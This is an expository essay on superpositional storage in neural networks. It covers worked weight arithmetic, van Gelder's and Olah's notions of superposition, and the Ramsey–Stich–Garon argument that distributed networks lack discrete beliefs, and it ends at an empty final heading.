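# Superpositional storage: whether contents that share one set of weights are individually encoded

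## How one set of weights can store several items

In superpositional storage, a neural network stores many items in the same set of connection weights, so that each weight helps to hold many items. (A neural network is a mathematical system, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns from examples.) The philosopher Andy Clark counted this among three features that make such networks appealing as models of the mind, according to a review of his work, *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*. The basic arithmetic is simple and undisputed, but there is disagreement about whether a trained network holds a separate representation of each item or holds one undivided state and merely responds as if it held many.

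### Units, weights and activation patterns

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, describes the standard picture. A network consists of many simple units, each with a number called its activation. Connections join the units, and each connection has a strength called its weight. One unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them, so an activation of 1 passing through a weight of 0.02 has an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit adds up the influences it receives and computes its own activation from the total. Input units take in the cue, output units carry the answer, and there may be hidden units between them.

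An activation pattern is the full set of these momentary values while the network processes one input. It disappears when the next input arrives. The weights remain, and for that reason, as Smolensky notes, researchers usually regard them as encoding what the system knows. Similarly, a guitar string stays under tension but produces a note only while it vibrates. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart write in *Distributed Representations* that, in memories of this type, "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere." The network keeps no copy of a pattern, but it can produce the pattern again because earlier learning changed the connection strengths.

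A network learns by changing its weights. The oldest rule for doing this goes back to the neurophysiologist Donald Hebb. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the change in a weight is the product of the activations at its two ends and a learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The later delta rule replaces the output activation with an error, which is the desired output minus the actual one. Backpropagation extends the same idea to networks with hidden units by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the error.

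The large language models behind current chatbots are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), each position in the text then has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block consists mainly of an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer gathers information from the current and earlier positions, weighted by relevance, and adds the result to the running vector. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one large weight matrix, applies a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back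 to the running vector. After the last block, the model converts the running vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the original transformer, the running vector had 512 numbers and the middle of the MLP layer had 2,048, so the two matrices in each MLP layer contained about two million weights. Current families of models range from under a billion parameters (weights and similar trained numbers) to many trillions, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026).

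The distinction between lasting weights and temporary activations applies here too. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a user's prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights. If a model learned from its training text that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, whatever it retained of that fact stays in its weights, even during long conversations about square roots.

### Two numbers in two weights

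The smallest useful example needs two input units, one output unit, and therefore two weights. The network is to store two items. Each item has a key, the cue vector that retrieves it, and a value, the thing retrieved. (Attention layers have "keys" and "values" of their own, but the model computes those afresh for each text, so they are activations and not stored items.)

The first key, k1, is (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71), and should retrieve the number 2. The second key, k2, is (1, −1)/√2, or about (0.71, −0.71), and should retrieve the number 4. Dividing by √2 gives each key a length of 1. The keys are at right angles, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero.

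To store the items, multiply each key by its number and add the results:

w = 2·k1 + 4·k2 ≈ (1.41, 1.41) + (2.83, −2.83) ≈ (4.24, −1.41)

Hebb's rule produces the same sum. If both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1, presenting k1 while holding the output at 2 adds 1.41 to each weight. Then presenting k2 while holding the output at 4 adds 2.83 to one weight and subtracts 2.83 from the other.

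To retrieve an item, present its key, multiply each input by its weight, and add:

w·k1 = 3 − 1 = 2

w·k2 = 3 + 1 = 4

Both answers are exact, apart from the rounding in the decimals above, but each weight combines contributions from both items. The first weight, 4.24, is the sum of 1.41 from the first item and 2.83 from the second. If the second weight is removed, the network's answer to both keys becomes 3, so damage to one connection spoils both items.

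Retrieval is exact because the keys are at right angles. When k1 is the cue, the term 4·k2 adds nothing to the answer because its effects through the two weights cancel. When keys are similar, these effects do not fully cancel, and each retrieval includes some error from the other item, called crosstalk.

Someone who found a network with the weights (4.24, −1.41) and no record of its training could not tell which items had been stored in it. The pair of items above would produce these weights, but so would storing 4.24 under the key (1, 0) and −1.41 under the key (0, 1), or storing a single number, about 4.47, under a key that points in the same direction as the weight vector.

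| First key and its value | Second key and its value | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) → 2 | (0.71, −0.71) → 4 | (4.24, −1.41) |
| (1, 0) → 4.24 | (0, 1) → −1.41 | (4.24, −1.41) |
| (0.95, −0.32) → 4.47 | (0.32, 0.95) → 0 | (4.24, −1.41) |

These are three of infinitely many possibilities. Any two perpendicular keys of length 1 work, each paired with the value the weights give for it. The weights don't fix the number of items either, since one value in the last row is zero, which leaves only one item.

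Testing the network on more cues would not show which items it was trained on, because different sets of items can produce the same sum, and networks with the same weights and units respond identically to every cue. The network trained on 2 and 4 will therefore also output 4.24 for the cue (1, 0), a response it was never trained to give.

The dispute arises because the weights don't determine the choice of keys. Once somebody fixes the keys k1 and k2, the weights divide in only one way, because only 2·k1 + 4·k2 gives this vector. Facts outside the weights might settle the choice of keys, such as the pairs that the trainer used or the cues that the network receives in use. It is much less clear whether such facts can make it true that a network holds two separate items, or only tell us how it came to be as it is.

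### Stores in which each item has its own part

Hinton and colleagues remark that the standard metaphors for memory are the filing cabinet and the computer database, which store a literal copy of each item and later fetch it. Anyone can count the letters in a filing cabinet by opening the drawers. They conclude that when every connection strength in a network helps to store many patterns, nobody can point to the place where a particular memory is. The philosopher Tim van Gelder went further in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, and treated the sharing of one space by several contents as the essence of distributed representation.

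Not every network stores its contents in superposition. Psychologists of the 1960s and 1970s modelled memory with semantic networks, in which labelled links connect concepts such as "cat" and "paws". Ramsey, Stich and Garon use one as their contrast case in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Each proposition in it has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one proposition without changing the rest of the network. It also makes sense to ask which propositions were used to answer a question, since a search through the network may finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

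### Vehicles, contents and five tests

Philosophers state the problem by distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. Egan's *How to think about mental content* uses "vehicle" for the physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behavior. The content is what the representation means. In a written shopping list, the vehicle is ink on paper, and the content is that somebody should buy milk. The same content can have many vehicles, such as ink, chalk or a voice message, and being able to tell two contents apart does not show that they have separate vehicles.

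The two-weight network has two different contents to store, "k1 goes with 2" and "k2 goes with 4", but only one weight vector. That vector is the only lasting candidate for their vehicle, since activation patterns differ from cue to cue but do not persist between cues. Whether each content has its own vehicle within the shared weights depends on what "its own" requires. There are at least five possible requirements, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them.

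1. *Separate location*: the item is held in parts of the network that hold no other item. A letter in its own folder meets this test, since a clerk can carry the folder away and disturb nothing else.
2. *Separable contribution*: the weights divide, in a way that is not arbitrary, into a sum with a distinct term for each item. A restaurant bill may show a single total, but the waiter's order slip divides it among the diners in one correct way.
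3. *Selective change*: somebody can alter or erase the item while the others stay as they were. Ramsey and colleagues imagine Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
4. *Selective activity*: the item can be causally active in an episode in which other stored items are idle. In another of their examples, Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and on a given day only the wish to talk takes her to the office.
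5. *Common kind*: all networks that store the item share some feature, describable in the network theory's own terms, in virtue of which they store it. People with measles all carry the same virus, whereas people who are late for work need have nothing of the sort in common.

Ramsey and colleagues include every test except separable contribution, in some form, and treat them as parts of one ordinary conception of belief. Separable contribution comes more naturally from the arithmetic of adding items together. An item in a filing cabinet passes the first four tests easily, which may be why it is easy to assume that an item must pass all of them or none.

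The two-weight network shows that an item can pass the test of selective change while failing the test of separate location. Its first item, the number 2 under k1, has no separate location because both weights depend on both items. Yet adding 3·k1, about (2.12, 2.12), to the weights makes k1 retrieve 5 instead of 2. The delta rule, with a learning rate of 1, makes the same correction when the output is 2 and the target is 5. The new weights, about (6.36, 0.71), give 5 for k1 and still give exactly 4 for k2, although both weights that store the second item have changed.

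The other three tests are harder to answer. On separable contribution, the sum 2·k1 + 4·k2 has a distinct term for each item, but someone would have to show that this division of the weights is better founded than those in the other rows of the table. On selective activity, when k1 is the cue, the second item's term adds 2 to the answer through the first weight and subtracts 2 through the second. One could call the item idle, since its total effect is zero, or active, since both of the weights it helped to set are used in the computation.

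As for a common kind, every network of this design that answers 2 to k1 has two weights that add up to about 2.83, whatever else it stores, and the theory can describe this shared feature. A skeptic may reply that this only restates the behavior, because the weights add up to 2.83 if and only if the network gives the right answer. The formula also relies on there being two weights and one output. Networks with hidden units, or with different numbers of units, have no feature this simple to compare.

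## What it means for stored contents to be superposed

In the two-weight network, both weights help hold both items. Van Gelder (1991) defined distributed representation by this kind of sharing, because he thought the usual definitions were too broad. In *What is the "D" in "PDP"?*, he was looking for a type of representation that could play the role in connectionism, the study of the mind through neural networks, that symbols play in the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation. ("PDP" is parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionism.) Distributed representation was the obvious candidate. But researchers applied the phrase to so many things that one of them, Feldman, concluded in 1989 that "the term has lost its usefulness."

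### Weaker senses of "distributed"

Under the most authoritative definition at the time, from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, a representation is distributed if each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Van Gelder objected that this mentions only activity, although a network's connection weights form patterns too. His more serious objection was that a pocket calculator satisfies the definition. In a four-bit register, 5 is 0101 and 6 is 0110. Each number is a pattern over all four bits, and each bit helps to represent many numbers during a calculation, but surely a calculator isn't distributed in any interesting sense.

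The simplest part of the definition is what van Gelder called extendedness. A representation is extended if it uses more resources than some minimum, which in a network is usually one unit per item. Extended representations can survive damage. Medieval scribes copied manuscripts so that the text would survive if one copy was lost, and the brain responds to a sight with a vast number of neurons, each tuned slightly differently, so losing one hardly matters. But extendedness doesn't guarantee this protection. A computer could store the number 7 as a row of seven 1s instead of the binary 111, and a single wrong bit would still corrupt it.

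Extendedness also fails to separate neural networks from older theories of the mind. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Michael Dawson, gives the mental image as a counterexample. Some psychologists hold that when people picture a scene, the brain lays out a literal depiction of it across the surface of the cortex. Such an image extends over many neurons, but each part depicts its own part of the scene, much as in a photograph, so it would be odd to call the image distributed.

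Coarse coding is more elaborate. Each unit responds to a wide range of circumstances, the ranges overlap, and the network pools the responses to get a precise answer. Suppose one unit is active whenever a target is in the left two thirds of the visual field, and another whenever it is in the right two thirds. If both are active, the target is in the middle third. Dawson points out that a Venn diagram works the same way, since each circle gives a rough location and the overlap gives a finer one. Psychologists have used such diagrams to model how people reason through syllogisms, in theories that do not involve neural networks.

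### The same resources for every content

Van Gelder's own proposal was superposition. Two contents are superposed if the same resources represent both. Dawson reports that van Gelder's examples include "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights." In van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, a scheme is distributed when a single point in the space of possible representations represents many contents simultaneously. For a network with two weights, the space is a plane, and the weights (4.24, −1.41) are one point in it.

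Let R(c) be the set of resources that represent a content c at a given time. Two contents c1 and c2 are fully superposed if R(c1) = R(c2), partly superposed if the sets overlap but are not equal, and not superposed if they have no member in common.

The definition needs the words "at a given time" to exclude the calculator. Its register uses the same four bits for 5 and 6 at different times, so the two numbers would count as superposed if sharing resources were enough. But the register never represents both numbers at once, and each of its states stands for one number. This problem doesn't arise for weights, because a network stores all of its contents all the time.

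Van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees. A network may use some resources to store every content and others to store only a few, and networks differ in how many contents they can hold. The degree also depends on what one counts as a resource. Two letters in different folders of the same filing cabinet share a resource if one counts cabinets but not if one counts folders. In a neural network, the individual weight is a natural choice, but one could also count units, layers or the binary digits of each weight.

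Knowing that a system is a neural network isn't enough to determine how much its stored contents share the same weights. Dawson describes a 2005 experiment in which he, Medler and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem, interpreted what each of its 16 hidden units did, and made versions that each lacked one unit. Removing a unit caused more severe and specific damage when the unit's role was more local. A network can therefore develop fairly specialized parts that nobody built in, so researchers have to examine a particular network to find out whether it superposes its contents.

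Van Gelder nonetheless thought the definition was strict enough to exclude many kinds of representation while covering "virtually all paradigm cases of distribution" in brains, connectionism, psychology and optics.

### A hologram, a semantic network and a compressed file

The two-weight network fits the definition well, at least for the two items its trainer chose, and so does a hologram. A holographic plate records the interference between light from a scene and a second beam, called the reference beam. Light from the whole scene reaches every region of the plate, so each region helps to represent all of it, and a broken-off piece still shows the scene in less detail. Van Gelder noted that the plate has no natural division into units, so there is no minimum number of units for judging whether the hologram is extended. This is less of a problem for superposition, because the regions represent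 the same contents however the plate is divided. A plate can also hold several scenes, each recorded with the reference beam at a different angle, which then works like a key to that scene.

Dawson's objection concerns semantic networks and other models that describe a concept as a set of features. Suppose the features of "cat" are fur, paws and whiskers, and those of "dog" are fur, paws and barking. The nodes for fur and paws then help represent both animals, so the concepts are partly superposed. Yet such models are standard examples of classical, symbolic models, and van Gelder holds that distributed and symbolic representation are essentially incompatible.

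Van Gelder could answer that the overlap here has to be partial, because two concepts with exactly the same features would be indistinguishable in such a model. By contrast, the two items in the two-weight network use exactly the same weights and still differ, because their keys combine the weights differently. This answer works for full superposition, but a definition that allows degrees needs a threshold above which a representation counts as distributed, and I doubt there is a principled place to put one.

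A compressed file is an even harder case. Simple compression programs store a repeated phrase once and refer back to it, so two letters compressed into one archive share some parts of the file but not others. Arithmetic coding, a more thorough method, turns a whole text into one long fraction between 0 and 1, in which few digits belong to any one passage. A small example of such sharing is to store the numbers 2 and 4 as 2² × 3⁴ = 324. Changing the 2 to a 3 gives 648, and changing the 4 to a 3 gives 108. Either change alters all three digits, so every digit depends on both numbers.

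By van Gelder's definition, 2 and 4 appear to be fully superposed in 324, although the encoding is ordinary symbol manipulation. Anyone who knows the rule can tell that 324 encodes exactly those two items, in that order, because its only prime factorization is 2² × 3⁴. Sharing resources therefore can't be the only reason to doubt that a network's contents are distinct. The weights differ from 324 in how their contents are recovered. One general rule recovers both numbers from 324 and would do the same for any other pair, whereas the weights produce an output for any key, and no general rule determines which keys belong to stored items.

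In his later encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder describes the standard approach, his own included, as defining distribution by how represented items correspond to resources. He then concedes that this approach "may be misguided" and that the essence of the category may be some other property, citing a 1991 proposal by the philosopher John Haugeland. The hard cases give some support to this doubt. They suggest that superposition, though still a useful idea, describes how a system uses its resources without determining what kind of representation the system has.

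### Superposed weights and superposed features

The word "superposition" has since acquired another meaning in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers often find that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites vision-model neurons that respond to both poetry and dice. It also reports that the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

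One explanation is feature superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being about poetry, that corresponds to a direction in that space. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built small networks in which they could study the effect completely.

Three features can fit into two dimensions as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. We read a feature by multiplying the activation vector by that feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding the products. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present together, the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The arrangement works as long as features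 are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

Feature superposition concerns momentary activations, whereas superpositional storage concerns lasting weights, and either can occur without the other. The two-weight network stores both items in the same weights, but its two keys are at right angles in a two-dimensional input space, so there is no feature superposition. A lookup table with one row for each of the three arrows has feature superposition without superpositional storage. Each row holds one item and could be rewritten without changing the others, but the table's output vectors represent three features in two dimensions. A neuron that responds to both poetry and dice therefore doesn't prove that the network's knowledge of poetry shares weights with its knowledge of dice.

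Chris Olah's 2023 note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* distinguishes two ways that activations can be distributed, composition and superposition. Suppose binary neurons must represent objects in four colors and four shapes. A local code has one neuron for each of the 16 combinations. A compositional code needs eight neurons, four for the colors and four for the shapes, and represents a green square by turning on "green" and "square". A dense code needs only four neurons, because it assigns each combination one of their 16 possible patterns. Olah argues that composition and superposition are different strategies that compete for the same space, although people often place such codes on a single scale from local to distributed. Four neurons can represent four features that combine freely, or 16 objects that never appear together, but retrieving the 16 objects takes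 a nonlinear step.

This distinction gives van Gelder another answer to Dawson. The "fur" node in a semantic network means fur in every concept that uses it, so the concepts share meaningful parts, which is composition. The first weight in the two-weight network has no constant meaning across the two items it stores.

The two vocabularies still don't match. Olah calls the dense code "maximal superposition", but like the calculator's register, it holds one pattern for one object at a time. Van Gelder used the same kind of case as an example of what doesn't count as distributed representation.

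### Clark's account and the exchange with Marinov

Clark was interested in lasting weights and how they change. In his book *Associative Engines*, he lists superpositional storage as the first of three attractions of neural networks. Stich reviewed the book in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*.

The second attraction, intrinsic context sensitivity, means that a network may have no single way of representing a component of a larger pattern. In one of Smolensky's examples, a network represents coffee differently in different scenes. Jeffrey Elman's network, which predicts the next word in a sequence, represents a word differently each time it occurs, because the preceding words shape the internal representation. These representations needn't be arbitrary, though. In *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, a set of comments on Clark, the philosopher David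 Chalmers observes that when a network classifies animals, its vectors for cats and dogs lie much closer together than those for cats and elephants.

Clark's third attraction is strong representational change. He contrasts networks with a type of learning system that Jerry Fodor described, which starts with a fixed stock of concepts, such as GREEN and SQUARE, and learns by testing combinations of them. Such a system can never learn a concept it could not already express. A network that starts from random weights has no such stock, and Stich agrees that it is not useful to see random weights as the basic parts of a representational system.

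Marinov questioned whether any of this made connectionism distinctive. Clark's reply, *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), concedes that symbolic systems can also break concepts down into fine-grained features, and that some, such as ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples, learn from statistics. The differences are hard to see if one looks only at which inputs lead to which outputs. Clark argues that superposition shows up over a longer period, while the system is learning and when it later trains on new tasks.

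A table with one entry for k1 and one for k2 gives the same answers as the two-weight network, 2 and 4. The two systems differ when they are taught to answer 5 to a new cue, (1, 0). The table gains a third entry and its old answers stay the same. The network previously answered 4.24 to this cue, so the delta rule, with a learning rate of 1, adds 0.76 to the first weight. This also changes the network's answers to k1 and k2, to about 2.54 and 4.54.

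It seems to me that Clark is right that two systems can store items differently even when they currently give the same answers. But retraining doesn't always reveal the difference. When the trainer changed the answer to k1 from 2 to 5, the answer to k2 stayed at 4 because the two keys are at right angles. Interference is good evidence that items share weights, but a lack of interference doesn't show that they have separate ones.

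### Which contents are there to superpose?

Stich's more basic complaint was that Clark never explains what he means by "representation". Clark's book often suggests that a pattern is represented by the activation values the hidden units take on when the network receives it. If so, the representations are momentary states, and it isn't clear that the superposed weights represent anything. The activation values also change gradually during training, and Stich asks when they begin to represent the pattern, whether they can do so to a degree, and when, if ever, the network misrepresents a pattern it has learned.

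These questions arise even for a network with two weights. Suppose the delta rule has a learning rate of 0.5 and the trainer has presented k1 once, with a target of 2. The network now outputs 1. It might half represent the first item, represent it wrongly, or not represent it yet. Neither the arithmetic nor the definition of superposition determines which of these descriptions is correct.

Van Gelder's definition needs an answer to Stich, because contents are superposed only when the same resources *represent* them, and we must already know which contents the resources represent. The weights (4.24, −1.41) fit many different sets of items, and whether the items are superposed depends on which set the weights represent. If the items are 2 under k1 and 4 under k2, the superposition is complete. If they are 4.24 under (1, 0) and −1.41 under (0, 1), each weight holds one item, so the items pass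 the test of separate location and nothing is superposed. There is also no superposition if the network stores only one item.

The effects that Clark describes distinguish the network from a table, but they don't settle the matter. Two networks with the same weights and the same learning rule will respond identically to further training, whatever items their trainers had in mind.

This may not be a problem for van Gelder, who wanted to compare forms of representation and could take the list of contents from a separate theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. It matters more for anyone who argues that a network must contain many representations because it stores its items in superposition, since that premise already assumes that the items are there. The definition also doesn't imply that superposed contents aren't distinct, because two definite numbers can both be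 stored across all the digits of 324.

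## The argument that distributed beliefs are not separate states

Stored contents can share resources and still be distinct, but Ramsey and colleagues argued that some neural networks have no separate state for any proposition they store. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people have no beliefs.

This is a conditional form of eliminativism, the view that some category of thing that a theory mentions does not exist. Almost everyone is an eliminativist about witches, and chemists are eliminativists about phlogiston, the substance that burning was once supposed to release. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's 1988 article, had already suggested that if Smolensky's kind of network succeeded across psychology, the consequences would be far more radical than Smolensky allowed. The 1990 paper supplied the detailed argument, which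 has three premises:

1. *Common sense*: we ordinarily take beliefs to be functionally discrete states that have meanings and that cause behavior and other beliefs.
2. *Networks*: some networks store many propositions without having a functionally discrete state for any one of them.
3. *Elimination*: if those networks are the right models of human memory, nothing in people is similar enough to a belief, as common sense conceives it, to count as one.

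The paper doesn't argue that human memory works this way, and says it is too early to tell. It also predicts that some readers, finding it absurd to deny that people have beliefs, will conclude instead that these networks are bad models of memory.

### What common sense assumes

The argument treats everyday talk about beliefs and desires as a theory, usually called folk psychology. The theory's main entities are propositional attitudes, such as believing that the train is late or hoping that it is. Ramsey and colleagues use the name *propositional modularity* for the claim that these attitudes are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states" that help to cause other attitudes and, in the end, behavior.

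They explain "functionally discrete" mostly through examples. In one, Henry forgets only where the car keys are. They accept that a person needs many other beliefs to have this one, since nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators. But they argue that a person who has this background can gain or lose the single belief on its own.

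The other examples concern causes. One day, Alice went to her office only because she wanted to talk to her research assistant. She also wanted to send e-mail, but that wish didn't cause her to go, though it might have if she hadn't wanted to talk to her assistant.

Inspector Clouseau's case has the same structure but involves an inference. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. According to common sense, he may have used the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both, and there is usually a fact about which he used. He may have long known that the hotel was closed without using that knowledge in this inference.

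Semantic interpretability matters because people ordinarily generalize about one another on the basis of beliefs. If people believe snow will delay the train and then learn that it has snowed, they typically come to believe the train will be late. Such generalizations group everyone who shares a belief into one psychological kind, however much they differ otherwise. Philosophers call a predicate *projectable* if it supports lawlike generalizations, and in folk psychology "believes that the train will be late" counts as projectable.

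### Networks A and B

The premise about networks covers only models that meet three conditions. First, their weights store information in a widely distributed way. Second, their individual hidden units don't stand for anything we could easily name. Third, their designers offer them as models of cognition that compete with older psychological models, not as accounts of how the brain implements those models. Without the third condition, a network could implement beliefs the way wiring implements a computer program, and the lack of discrete beliefs at that level would prove little.

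Ramsey and colleagues built a small example network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each layer connects fully to the next, the network has 68 weights. It also has five biases, which are trained numbers that the hidden and output units add to their inputs. The first eight input units encode an animal and the last eight encode a property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues used backpropagation to train the network on ten true and six false propositions until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

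In a semantic network, a modeler can check whether a search reached a given proposition's node. In Network A, many weights, biases and hidden units take part in every answer, and each helps encode many propositions. "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" concludes that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role. If so, stored propositions fail the test of selective activity, and nothing in a mind like Network A could make it true that Clouseau drew one of his possible inferences rather than another.

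They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's throughout, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition. They use this contrast to argue that networks storing the same proposition need not form a common kind, an argument they credit to Jerry Fodor. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many others, each trained on a slightly different list. They argue that these networks share no projectable feature that a connectionist theory could describe. In common-sense psychology, everyone who believes that dogs have fur belongs to one psychological kind, whereas in connectionist theory the networks that store this information are only "a chaotically disjunctive set".

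The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Training usually starts from random weights, so even two networks trained on the same 16 propositions would differ throughout, unless they started from the same weights. So widespread differences don't show that the added proposition is spread throughout Network B.

The published input codes show that the network stores "Fish have eggs" partly separately. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, and it is the only property code that turns on the first two of the eight property units. These two units are at 0 for every other proposition, so their eight connections to the hidden units have no effect there. Backpropagation changes these connections only when their input units are active, which happens only during training on "Fish have eggs". A modeler could reset these weights so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs"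 exactly as they respond to "Fish have legs", which the network rejects. The network would then reject "Fish have eggs" too, and its answers to the other 16 propositions would not change.

"Fish have eggs" therefore passes the test of selective change in Network B. It still has no separate location, because the network also uses shared weights to answer it. The result depends on an accident of the coding, since every other input unit is on for at least five of the propositions. But the accident is in the paper's own example, and the widespread differences between the two networks did not reveal it.

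The codes also raise a question about what Network A learned. The table gives the correct answers for the combinations in the training set and the network's answers to the two combinations tested afterwards.

| Property | Code | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | untrained |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | untrained |
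| legs | 00111100 | true | untrained, accepted | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | untrained, rejected | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | untrained | false | true |

One rule gives every answer in the table. For dogs and cats, the proposition is true if the property's code contains four or six 1s, and for fish it is true if the code contains two. Two hidden units would be enough to compute this rule, and Network A had four. Someone would have to analyze its weights to find out whether it learned the rule or something messier. If it did learn the rule, it didn't need to store 16 separate things, which would help explain why nobody can find 16 separate states in it. It would then be a poor guide to memory for unrelated facts, such as where Henry's keys are and whether the village hotel is open.

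### Four objections that the authors considered

One objection is that such tiny networks are not serious models of memory. Daniel Dennett and others doubted that a network that can learn fifteen or twenty propositions could be scaled up to thousands. Other critics said that these networks can't generalize, or that Henry can learn where the keys are from a single remark, without the massive retraining a network would need. Ramsey and colleagues answer the charge about generalization by citing the network's correct answers about cats. Their main reply is that they are defending a conditional, and bad models of memory would only make its "if" clause false. This is correct, but it means that the argument gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs until better evidence links such networks to human memory.

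The objection of most lasting importance is that Network A may store its propositions discretely in a way that nobody has noticed. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, and a list of what is at each address wouldn't reveal where the sentence is. Even so, someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest alone. The authors concede that a trained network might contain such a hidden coding, and that finding one would "seriously undermine" their case. They admit they have no argument that comes close to ruling it out, but hold that the critic must show that such a coding is likely, not merely possible.

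This concession makes the premise about networks an empirical one. Failing to see a pattern in 73 numbers is weak evidence that none exists, and researchers have since developed methods for splitting trained weights into separate components. The concession is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that questions about the role of a single proposition make no sense, because a question that a discovery could answer must already have a meaning.

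Other critics proposed that each proposition is encoded in the hidden units' activation pattern. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which mark a point in a four-dimensional space. Other propositions have their own points, which researchers can group by cluster analysis. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although they rarely think about it. A person also has many such beliefs at once, whereas a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

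A belief might instead be the network's lasting *disposition* to produce a certain pattern, just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when no water is nearby. Ned Block and Frank Jackson both suggested something like this. Ramsey, Stich and Garon agree that such dispositions last, but deny that they are discrete. When the network responds to one proposition, they see no way to say that its disposition to respond to a second played a part while its disposition to respond to a third did not, so Clouseau's two beliefs would again be inseparable.

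This reply addresses selective activity but not selective change. As in the network with two weights, a trainer can sometimes change the answer to one key without changing the answer to another. The authors use "functionally discrete" for both properties, so readers can easily miss that a network might have one without the other.

### Does common sense make claims about inner causes?

Dennett and Clark both reject the premise about common sense. As Stich explains in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Dennett holds that a believer is anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and in detail by assuming that it is rational and has suitable beliefs and desires, regardless of what is inside it. On this view, people would still have beliefs even if the premise about networks were true.

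Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, compares folk psychology to a thermometer. A parent can use a thermometer to learn that a child is ill, but it isn't meant to identify the precise illness. Similarly, a friend's belief that a film starts at 11 p.m., when it starts at 10, explains why the friend is late, even if the belief depends on scattered and partly conflicting information in many parts of the brain. Clark thinks that belief talk describes the skills and knowledge of a whole agent, and that it is a mistake to look for a part of the agent that matches each belief.

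"Whatever is inside" is too broad, because it seems to include a robot that looks up every response in a gigantic table, or a human-looking body that Martians operate from a distance. To exclude such cases, Clark added in *Associative Engines* that believers must be able to judge that they have misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich replied that his cat surely can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, but that many people in his family would insist that it has beliefs.

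In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark excludes the table for a different reason. We assume that people's actions often draw on stored traces of their experiences, and a table with a ready-made output for every input has no such traces. This is sensible, but it concedes part of the position that the thermometer comparison was meant to defend. If we assume that a stored trace helped to cause an action, it seems natural also to ask which one.

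Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, proposes a compromise in which beliefs are only moderately discrete. Common sense distinguishes the belief that led to an action from another that could have done so, but only against a large background of other beliefs and skills. If that background changed greatly, each belief's content and causal role would change too. Corbi thinks that representations in a network can also be moderately discrete, because each can be more or less operative depending on how active the connections that encode it are. But applying this idea requires knowing which features of the connections encode which representation, and if the premise about networks is true, there is no fact about which features do. Corbi weakens the common-sense requirement without showing that Network A meets the weaker version.

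Bogdan's rejection is more sweeping. He argues that commonsense psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, not an early theory of the mind, and that it is not committed to any particular mental architecture. Stich replies to claims of this sort that philosophers, himself included, had been announcing what ordinary people think without doing the research. The review calls for "serious empirical work" if the existence of beliefs depends on the matter.

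### Causes without separate parts

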